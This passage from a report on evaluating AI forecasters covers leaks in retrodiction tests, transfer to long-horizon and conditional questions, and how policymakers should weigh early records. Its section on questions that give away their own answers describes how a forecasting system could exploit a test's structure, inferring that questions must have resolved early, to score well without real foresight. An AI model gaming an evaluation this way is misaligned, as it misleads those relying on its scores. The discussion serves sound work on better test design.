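Saving the pages in advance is the more reliable defence. When FutureSearch writes a forecasting question, its research agents collect and store 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about it. Later versions of its forecaster can search only this collection. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and the second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's published method still used live Google rankings to order the saved pages, so some hints from later events may have remained.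 An evaluator can avoid these hints by ranking the pages with simple word matching or older software.

### Questions that give away their own answers

If someone asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, and says the answer is already known, the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A system can work this out without remembering her death or searching for it, as long as it knows it is taking a retrodiction test, in which every question has already been resolved.

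This is another form of the early-resolution bias in live rankings, and Paleka and colleagues found it in published datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a test from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of them had resolved before their deadlines, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. If an honest forecaster would score 0.20 on such questions and a system that infers they must have resolved early scores zero, the system's average improves by about 0.008 on the first dataset and by about 0.02 on the second, which was the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

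Paleka and colleagues don't claim that existing systems reason this way. But a developer who tunes a system on such a dataset will reward it for giving high probabilities to events with distant deadlines, whether or not the system infers why these forecasts score well. As in live rankings, the remedy is to leave out questions whose deadlines have not passed.

### Questions written after the event

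To get more questions, some researchers have language models write them from news articles published after the model's cutoff. The articles mostly report things that happened, so the questions are mostly about things that happened too. One question in a set that Hui Dai and colleagues generated asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have given it a probability near 0%, but a forecaster who knew that the questions came from the news would answer Yes. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the set is this specific.

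They also tested how far the wording alone reveals the answers. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in Dai and colleagues' set, gave it no news and tested it on the later ones. It was right up to about 80% of the time, although it can't have known anything about the events. On Metaculus questions, which people wrote in advance, the same method was right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing.

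Questions about failure are often missing for a related reason. Suppose 100 small companies are operating in January, 5 of them close during the year, and 57 of the other 95 increase their revenue. Someone who writes questions from the next year's news will find few articles about the five that closed. Leaving those five out gives a success rate of 60%, but the rate for all the companies operating in January is 57%. The bias favours optimistic forecasters and is largest where failure is most common. Paleka and colleagues describe the mechanism but don't estimate how large the bias is in existing datasets.

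Some researchers add altered versions of the questions that reverse the answers. This balances Yes and No but leaves the questions just as oddly specific. A better method is to write questions before the events, as Bosse and colleagues' software did with 1,499 questions, and save them for later tests.

### Did the results hold up?

Four systems with strong results on past questions have some later evidence to compare them with:

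| System | On past questions | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2024 | Brier 0.0934; human crowd 0.0952 | Failed on a different set of questions |
| AIA Forecaster, 2025 | Brier 0.1076; superforecasters 0.1110 | Live: 0.1002; market price 0.1111 |
| Foresight-32B | Brier 0.179; a larger Qwen model 0.211 | First on Prophet Arena's live sports questions |
| Mantic's fine-tuned model | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 with training (higher is better) | Mantic has placed well in live Metaculus tournaments |

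All the figures for past questions come from the systems' makers, as do AIA Forecaster's live scores.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced in 2024 that its system, built on GPT-4o, was a superhuman forecaster. Its lead over the crowd was too small to distinguish from luck, and depended on rescaling the system's probabilities but not the crowd's. Halawi soon reported that the result didn't hold on other questions, and objected that GPT-4o's stated training cutoff didn't guarantee that it knew nothing later. The system had also searched the web with date filters, which could have let later information through. Halawi's replication was only a series of social media posts, but nobody has since confirmed the original claim in a live test. Live tests only began to show AI systems level with the best humans two years after the announcement.

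The evidence for Bridgewater's system, *AIA Forecaster*, is better. Its developers used a language model to flag suspicious search results, checked 502 results by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked later information. When they removed every flagged forecast, the system's Brier score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The true leak rate may be somewhat higher, because 9 of the 421 checked results that the model had not flagged (2.1%) also contained leaks. The model caught 16 of the 25 leaks in the sample, so removing the flagged forecasts would have left some leaks in.

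The system's memory may also leak answers. The past questions resolved between July 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's o3, one of the models the developers tested, had a stated cutoff of May 2024 but came out in April 2025, so the stricter release-date rule would exclude many of the questions.

For the live test, the developers asked the system about open prediction markets on seven nights in August 2025 and scored the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, a difference that could be luck with only 64 questions. A sample of markets that close within days of a forecast may also be skewed by the early-Yes bias. Still, if leaks had produced the earlier scores, the system should have done much worse on live questions, and it doesn't appear to have. On past questions from heavily traded markets, it had trailed the price by 0.015.

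The live test included no superforecasters, so it doesn't test the claim that the system equals them. Without search, the system scored 0.123 on past ForecastBench questions but 0.361 on the live markets, which is far worse than answering 50% every time. The gap may exist because the live markets depended more on that week's news, or because the models remembered something about the events of 2024, but the published scores don't show which.

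Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B and Mantic's model were both trained on past forecasting questions, which adds another way for answers to leak. Training on a question about who won an election helps a model answer every question that depends on the result, so the test questions must all be later than the training questions.

The live evidence for both Foresight-32B and Mantic's fine-tuned model is weaker than it looks. Foresight-32B came first on sports questions, but its retrodiction result was on Metaculus questions, which mostly cover other subjects. Mantic's live tournament rankings are good evidence about Mantic, but its entries may not have used the fine-tuned model. On a yes/no question, the reported improvement from 38.6 to 45.8 is roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%.

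### What a credible test needs

An evaluator can close most of these routes, though each step reduces the number of usable questions. Someone has to write the questions and save the web pages on the forecast date, before anyone knows that a test will need them. The system should then search only the saved pages, using a ranking method that doesn't reflect later events. Every question should date from after the release of every model in the system, including the one that summarizes the news, and the question's deadline should have passed by the day of the test.

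The evaluator should also publish a leak audit, which involves reading a random sample of search results by hand for leaked answers and reporting the score with and without the affected questions. Including some questions whose answers nobody could have predicted also helps. For example, guessing at random would pick the winners of at least 70 out of 100 nearly tied contests only about once in 25,000 tries, so a system that does this well suggests a leak.

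Finally, the test should cover several separate periods, because one election or war can decide many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues point out that the evaluator has to move the forecast date as well as the resolution dates. If a system forecasts from September 2024 about both early and late 2025, the same US presidential election affects both sets of questions.

These conditions conflict. Testing a model on three separate six-month periods after its release requires a model at least 18 months old, and by then its maker will have replaced it, probably more than once. FutureSearch puts the usable window for its tests at a few months, because testing further back would require an older and much weaker model. An evaluator can instead keep the search tools and prompts fixed and test each new model on the months after its release. This covers more periods, but it measures the tools and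 prompts across a series of models, not the latest model.

Retrodiction is most useful for comparing versions of one system, because leaks that help both versions equally cancel out. But a version that runs more searches will find more leaked pages, and its developers may wrongly conclude that extra searching improves its forecasts.

Even a clean retrodiction test can cover only short horizons. Every question has to open after the model's release and reach its deadline before the test, so an evaluator can test a model released six months ago only on horizons shorter than six months.

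## Does skill on quick questions carry over to the slow ones that policy needs?

Nearly all the questions used to score AI forecasters resolved within months. Policymakers also want to know how a pension system will be doing in 2045, what a tariff would do to employment, or how likely a pandemic is. Such questions have longer horizons, and the answers often depend on a choice that nobody has made yet. Many concern rare events, and some concern unprecedented ones. Skill on quick questions may carry over despite one of these differences but not another, so each needs its own evidence.

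### Years instead of weeks

The best evidence on long-range forecasting is about human forecasters. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then collected experts' forecasts for about two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

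A later study, published in 2023 by Tetlock and three colleagues, gave experts a better chance by choosing things that change slowly. It covered forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened for borders, where specialists had no edge at short range. This is some evidence that short-range skill on a topic is some guide to long-range skill on the same topic, but it comes from only two topics.

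In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed past exercises that made forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people made forecasts about both the near and the distant future. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first questions to come due and found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of the risk of human extinction. The near-term scores were therefore no help in deciding whose long-term estimates to believe.

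The record for AI systems is much shorter. On ForecastBench's database questions, the longest forecasts that have come due were made one year ahead, and only systems that were forecasting by December 2025 have results at that range. A system that first entered in late May 2026, just in time for the July ranking, got its first 180-day results in late November. FutureEval has no questions that take years to resolve. Some models did better at longer range on Prophet Arena, but most of its contracts are about sports, where even the longer forecasts rarely look years ahead.

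Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may eventually help show whether skill on quick questions carries over to slow ones, but most of its questions are still open. The group, which monitors American democracy, published forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, and readers can sort them by horizon and outcome.

### Why the curve can't be extended

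How scores change between 7, 30 and 180 days depends on the kind of question as well as the forecaster, so extending the trend to ten years can mislead. The table gives the expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, on two kinds of question. The first is whether an exchange rate will be above a threshold on a given date. The rate moves at random and starts above the threshold by twice its typical weekly movement. The second is whether an event with a constant 20% risk per year will have happened by the date.

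| Horizon | Exchange rate above the threshold | Event has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 4 weeks | 0.134 | 0.017 |
| 6 months | 0.227 | 0.094 |
| 3 years | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 10 years | 0.249 | 0.096 |

On the exchange-rate question, the score worsens most in the first month. A straight line through the first two scores would reach 0.95 at six months, but the actual score is 0.227. On the other question, the score worsens for three years and then improves, because after ten years the event has probably happened. The scores change even though the forecaster is equally skilled in every row, so an evaluator has to compare systems with a simple baseline at each horizon. No such comparison exists yet for horizons of several years.

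Some slow questions may be more predictable than quick ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that someone who fully understood AI and economics could say whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, whereas nobody can predict much about a football match between two equal teams. That may be right in principle, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide which of today's systems understands economics best.

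The ranking of two systems can also change with horizon, because they may have different strengths. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage over people is how fast it does research. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic, and for another it watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such documents help a great deal a week before a question resolves but very little ten years before.

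### What a policy would change

The answer to a conditional question is how likely an event is if some other event or policy occurs, while the answer to a causal question is the difference the policy itself would make. Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists.

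Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose the winner has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Democrats win | Bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time, and in those cases the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 53.3%. If the Republicans win, the same calculation gives 32.5%. A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster therefore reports a gap of about 21 percentage points, but a voter would be wrong to read this as the effect of electing Democrats, which is zero in this example.

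Forecasting each row separately removes the error, because the winner makes no difference within a row. The experts Alexander spoke to proposed doing this on a larger scale by adding variables such as the previous state of the economy and whether there is a war, forecasting every combination, and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

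The method only works if the system includes the right variables. If it leaves out the 2026 economy, the 21-point error remains no matter how good the other forecasts are. Including too many variables is also a problem, because holding constant a tax cut that only one party would pass removes part of the effect the voter wanted to know about.

These forecasts are harder to score than to make. A conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If governments adopt one in ten of the policies in a benchmark, an evaluator who needs 440 resolved questions has to ask 4,400. Even when a government adopts a policy, nobody sees what would have happened without it. For example, one system might forecast that a policy would cut the chance of a recession from 50% to 30%, while another forecasts a 30% chance either way. If the government adopts the policy, both systems get the same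 score because both gave 30% for that case, although only the first forecast was a reason to adopt it.

The little direct evidence on AI isn't encouraging. Alexander reports, without giving figures, that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025 and that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they hadn't entirely understood the concept. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump, and thought in November 2026 that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. They are preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

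Half of ForecastBench's original 1,000 questions paired two events, such as a record high for US shares and a recession, and Karger and colleagues asked models for the probability of every combination. Dividing the chance that both happen by the chance of a recession gives a conditional forecast, the chance of a record high if there is a recession. But none of the 200 questions put to people were of this kind, because superforecasters' time is expensive, so the results can't be used to compare models with superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

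For causal questions, the institute plans to use Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can load a saved game, replay it many times from that point and count how often, say, a war breaks out. If a war breaks out in 40 of 100 replays, its probability is about 40%, with a standard error of 5 points. The researcher can then change one thing in the saved game, such as a treaty, and replay it to measure the effect. The standard error of the measured effect is about 7 points with 100 replays of each version and about 2 points with 1,000. This lets an evaluator score forecasts of the change's effect, which is impossible with real governments.

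Freeciv's value as a test depends on whether the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting is similar in the game and in the world. Alexander sees no obvious reason why it shouldn't be. It might differ because Freeciv has written rules, so a model can look up much of what causes what, while in economic policy people disagree mainly about the causes. A poor result in Freeciv would therefore be more informative than a good one.

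### Events that almost never happen

Many of the forecasts that governments need most concern unlikely events, where skill changes average scores only slightly. If each event in a set has a 5% chance, a forecaster who always says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Perfect foresight scores zero, so skill can improve on that by at most 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for events with even odds.

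| How often such events happen | Most that skill can gain, Brier | Most that skill can gain, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |

Real skill at forecasting rare crises can improve a Brier score only slightly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible crises happen. One system rightly gives 21% to 200 of them and 1% to the rest, so the 200 contain about 42 of the 50 crises. A foreign ministry would find that list very valuable. Yet the system's Brier score is 0.0411, only 0.0064 better than saying 5% every time. Such a gain disappears in a benchmark that mixes these questions with ordinary ones. Even in a benchmark made up only of these questions, detecting the gain with 80% power takes about 680 independent questions, or about 8,200 if the events are ten times as rare.

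In a 2010 study of sports forecasts by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, a model that used only which team was playing at home had a typical error of 14.5 points on American football games, not far behind betting markets at about 13. Few games are lopsided, so ignoring which team was better added little to the model's error. Reeves and colleagues warned that the gap might be larger in policy analysis, where the predictions of most interest may be about extreme probabilities. When they scored only the lopsided games, the simple model's error rose to 15.1, while those of the better methods hardly changed.

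Evaluators can follow this example and score rare events separately against their base rate, but they can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced a dashboard on which a group of leading language models forecasts the probability of AI catastrophes. The institute supports this by noting that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy. That accuracy was measured on ForecastBench, where the scored questions mostly concern riots, share prices and elections within a few months, so it is little evidence of whether a model can tell a 0.3% risk from a 3% one.

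The institute reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If a system forecasts 3% and no catastrophe happens, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only 0.997/0.97, or 1.03. About 110 independent questions with the same two forecasts would all have to resolve without a catastrophe before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. If a catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favour the system by 10 to 1.

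### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a useful test of novelty, because much of what happened had no precedent and many forecasts about it have already come due. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked some of them, including Todd's own:

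| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
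| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters, who were the best in the world at geopolitical questions, also did worse than subject experts on an AI question in the 2022 tournament. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the experts had given the correct outcome 3.7 times as much probability.

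The misses in Todd's record aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and anyone who bet that it would slow was then too low on every measure. Forecasters haven't always been too low, though. Most rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at forecasts 352 AI scientists had made six years earlier of when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged them, taken together, to be "just right".

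The forecasting miss that has attracted the most attention concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof, with a computer-checkable version, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Navier–Stokes was the second Millennium Problem to be solved and the first solved by an AI.

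Whether the 5% was wrong depends on what the question counted as solving, and Alexander only summarizes the question. Other questions about the same event were stricter. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave that a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030.

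Under LEAP's rules, the September proof can't count before September 2028. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for this reason, and will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though the AI achievement in question came a year before the deadline. Mayland earned that score by reading the rules carefully, which is a forecasting skill but not foresight about AI. The panel's median forecasts for 2030 were about 20%, and these may also score well, because the Clay institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

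A forecast that gives an event a low probability can score well until the event happens. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The crowd gave it a 1% chance, no AI solved one by then, and the forecast had a Brier score of 0.0001. That score would not have helped anyone choosing a forecaster for 2026 to tell who saw the breakthrough coming.

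Suppose the 5% question did count the September proof. A rival who had said 50% would have given the outcome ten times the probability (0.5/0.05), so an observer who had trusted the first forecaster ten times as much as the rival should now trust the two equally. By comparison, a forecaster who rightly says 70% when a rival says 60% needs about 107 independent questions, on average, to build a 10-to-1 lead in the evidence.

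If the question instead required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, it will resolve No, and the evidence favours the 5% forecaster over the 50% forecaster by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9.

The factor of 10 also requires a rival who said 50% beforehand, and there were few. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, and the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024 was about 2054. One exception was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. Singling out Schmidt afterwards as the better forecaster repeats the error of picking the winner from a large field, unless his other forecasts from that time count too. The miss counts mainly against forecasts of AI progress, and it would be odd to trust someone much less on elections because of it.

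### Reasons to expect some transfer

Much of the method is the same for quick and slow questions. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it estimated 7% and explained that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's products were at least five years from the market, and that few people would take a daily spray against a mild illness. A good forecaster would take the same steps for a question about next month, breaking the event into requirements and checking each against the past.

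Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This is evidence that the systems can reproduce a superforecaster's judgement on a 14-year question, but not that the judgement is right. Superforecasters have no track record on questions that long, and the systems and the superforecaster may share the same error, as forecasters did about AI.

A better argument that skill carries over is that forecasting systems have improved mostly because the general models underneath them did, with elaborate scaffolds adding about nine months' worth of progress. Companies train the general models to write software, do mathematics and answer questions of every kind, not only to predict this quarter's events. The gains on short questions are therefore unlikely to be limited to them, and a model that reasons better about next month's election probably also reasons better about a pension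 system in 2045.

But general ability doesn't carry over equally to all kinds of questions. The models that did worse on conditional questions were approaching superforecasters' accuracy on ordinary ones, and the human and AI forecasters who did best on geopolitics underestimated the pace of AI progress. The case for transfer is fairly strong for questions that differ from the tested ones only in having a horizon a year or two longer. It is weakest for conditional questions, where the only direct test so far found a gap, and for the causal forecasts that would be built from them. The institute's new conditional benchmark will show whether better models have since narrowed that gap.

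## How much weight should a policymaker give an early record?

Policymakers usually have to decide before a forecasting system's record is complete. Suppose a system's average Brier score on 100 resolved questions is 0.02 better than the crowd's. Some of that edge is probably luck, but waiting for conclusive evidence could mean years of decisions without the system's help. The standard Bayesian method for such cases is called shrinkage. The policymaker starts with an estimate of how large such edges usually are and moves it towards the observed edge. The more precise the evidence, the further the estimate moves.

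### Shrinking the apparent edge

Suppose the policymaker's starting belief, or prior, is that a system's edge over the crowd averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. About two-thirds of systems would then be within 0.01 of the crowd, and only one in 44 would be more than 0.02 better. The observed edge has a standard error of 0.015, which is what 100 independent questions give if s, the standard deviation of the score differences, is 0.15. Each number gets a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty:

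weight of the prior = 1/0.01² = 10,000

weight of the record = 1/0.015² ≈ 4,444

estimated edge = (10,000 × 0 + 4,444 × 0.02) / 14,444 ≈ 0.006

When the policymaker takes the prior into account, less than a third of the system's apparent edge over the crowd remains. The chance that the system is better than the crowd at all is about 77%, compared with 91% if the policymaker ignored the prior.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior. It would be 0.013 with a prior standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.002 with one of 0.005. A prior centred on zero is optimistic for a system picked at random from ForecastBench, where most entries did worse than the market price. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitical events because nobody can remove most of the remaining error. If they are right,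 large edges over a good human crowd hardly exist, which supports a narrow prior. The policymaker should write the prior down before seeing any scores, since anyone who already knows the result can choose a prior that supports it.

Shrinkage also corrects for the winner's curse if the prior accurately describes the field. Cassi's system leads the market price by 0.022, with a standard error of about 0.009, and the same prior reduces that lead to 0.012.

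The prior matters much less when the data are precise. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that its bot team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points a question, with a standard error of about 1.8. A pessimist who expected the bots to trail by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10, would now estimate a gap of 1.5 points. Someone who expected no gap, with a standard deviation of 5, would estimate 1.1 points.

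### Adding weaker evidence

Other evidence enters the same sum with its own weight. Each row below adds one item to the original 100 questions:

| Evidence added | Estimated edge |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| 300 more resolved questions with the same average edge | 0.013 |
| Proxy score showing an edge of 0.01, taken at face value | 0.010 |
| The same proxy score, allowing for errors in the price | 0.007 |
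| Retrodiction showing an edge of 0.05, taken at face value | 0.024 |
| The same retrodiction, allowing for leaks | 0.008 |

The system is unlikely to repeat its edge of 0.02 on the 300 extra questions. If the policymaker's estimate is right, its edge on them will average about 0.006, and the estimate will not change. A policymaker should therefore expect a promising system's apparent edge to shrink as more questions resolve, even if nothing is wrong with the system.

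The proxy score in the table compares the forecasts with market prices a month later. Its standard error is only 0.003, but the fourth row adds an uncertainty of 0.02 for systematic errors in the price. More open questions would reduce the standard error but not the uncertainty from systematic errors.

The retrodiction has a standard error of 0.01, so at face value it gets more weight than the live record. The last row assumes that leaks contributed 0.03 of the retrodiction's edge, with an uncertainty of 0.02. The edge then falls to 0.02, and the retrodiction gets less than half the weight of the 100 live questions. An evaluator who has saved the search results in advance and audited them for leaks can justify a smaller adjustment for leaks.

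### Questions unlike the tested ones

These calculations apply only to questions like the tested ones. The policymaker needs a separate discount for other questions, such as those with long horizons or conditions attached. If a system's edges on quick and slow questions have a correlation of 0.5 and the same prior applies to both, the expected edge on slow questions is half the estimated edge on quick ones, or about 0.003.

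More quick questions don't remove this discount. Even if we knew that the system's edge on quick questions was exactly 0.02, we would estimate its edge on slow ones at 0.01, with an uncertainty of about 0.009. That estimate assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two edges, which is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for AI systems at horizons of several years. For conditional questions, the prior should be below zero, because models did significantly worse on them in the one direct test.

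A policymaker also has to fix the discount before seeing the forecasts. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are good, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the first forecast that challenged a strong belief. His reason has some merit, since forecasters have repeatedly misjudged AI. But a policymaker who discounts only the unwelcome forecasts will just confirm their own opinions.

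### From an edge to a probability

A policymaker needs to know what to believe when the crowd says 20% and the system says 35%. Suppose the true probability lies a fraction w of the way from the crowd's forecast to the system's. Let D be the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The crowd's expected Brier score is then worse than the best possible by w²D and the system's by (1 − w)²D. The system's edge is the difference, (2w − 1)D, so

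w = ½ (1 + edge/D).

If the two forecasts typically differ by 15 points, D is 0.0225. The estimated edge of 0.006 then gives a w of about 64% and a combined forecast of about 30%. Taking the edge of 0.02 at face value would give a combined forecast of 34%. With no edge, w is one half and the combined forecast is 27.5%, because two equally accurate forecasters who disagree deserve equal weight. If the system is worse than the crowd by 0.01 on some type of question, the combined forecast for that type is 24%.

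An AI forecaster still has a good deal of influence after shrinkage. Even a system no better than the crowd should move a policymaker's view if it reached its forecast independently.

### When the difference changes a decision

Suppose an outbreak would cause £100 million in losses, and a health ministry could prevent all of them by spending £25 million on preparations. The ministry should prepare if the probability of an outbreak is above 25%. In general, it should act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. If preparing would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 50%.

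| Cost of preparing | Threshold | Crowd (20%) | Combined (30%) | System (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 10% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| £25 million | 25% | Don't | Prepare | Prepare |
| £32 million | 32% | Don't | Don't | Prepare |
| £50 million | 50% | Don't | Don't | Don't |

The weight given to the system's record affects the decision only when the threshold for preparing lies between the two forecasts. If preparing costs £10 million or £50 million, the threshold falls outside that range, so the ministry doesn't have to settle how good the system is.

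Whether the ministry can undo the step also matters. Suppose preparing costs £30 million, which the ministry can't get back, and the probability of an outbreak is 30%. Preparing and not preparing then have the same expected cost. But if the ministry waits a month, it will learn whether the probability is 10% or 50%, with equal chance of each, and preparing will by then cost £36 million. At 50% it would prepare, and at 10% it would accept an expected loss of £10 million. Waiting therefore costs £23 million on average, £7 million less than acting now, if no outbreak starts during that month. When better information is coming soon, an irreversible step needs a probability well above the simple threshold. If the ministry could cancel its order for a refund, it would have no reason to wait.

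The value of a system also depends on what the ministry would use without it. Harford reports overall ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. When these scores are converted to Brier scores, the AI systems are 0.0006 behind superforecasters and 0.041 ahead of ordinary people. A ministry that already employs a superforecasting team gains little accuracy from such a system, but one that would otherwise rely on an untrained official's guess may gain a lot. If a well-traded market covers the question, the alternative is the market price.

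### Three views of using AI forecasters now

Supporters of immediate use base their case mostly on ordinary questions. Alexander argues that it would be foolish to doubt the systems' forecasts of events like those they have been tested on. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's contest. One win on about 50 questions doesn't prove much, but it fits the other evidence.

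The better argument for AI forecasters is that human ones are slow and expensive. Hiring human superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so few institutions do it, and only for a few questions. De Neufville adds that a single probability was never much use to decision makers, who also want to know why something is likely and what would change it. An AI forecaster can answer a hundred follow-up questions in an afternoon. De Neufville works with Preseen, which would profit from demand for such answers.

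Others want to keep people involved. Good Judgment says it always does so in its client work. It hasn't found that language models match its superforecasters there, though it calls the sample small. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the US Federal Reserve had finished raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market prices can't avoid following such swings. That is a fair criticism of systems that copy prices, but it rests on a single case that Good Judgment chose.

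Supporters of human involvement also include people who don't sell forecasts. At a June 2026 conference described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem argued that predictions should inform officials up to the point of decision and that a person should be responsible for what follows. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting should complement the methods intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Involving a person improves the forecasts only if that person knows something the system doesn't, but Kayyem's argument about responsibility would apply either way.

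A third group objects to the delegation itself. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, which is troubling when powerful companies produce them. Harford himself objects that people learn by forecasting. Scenario exercises make experts and decision makers think together, and research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Improving a system's Brier score would not resolve either objection. Harford's is easier to address, because officials can make their own forecasts before they look at the machine's.

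### What governments actually do

The best-documented official use involves human crowds. A public forecasting platform in the United States began at Georgetown University as Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. RAND (2024) offered it to "warfighters, the intelligence community, and analysts across government". RAND (2025) said it aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The programme has since ended.

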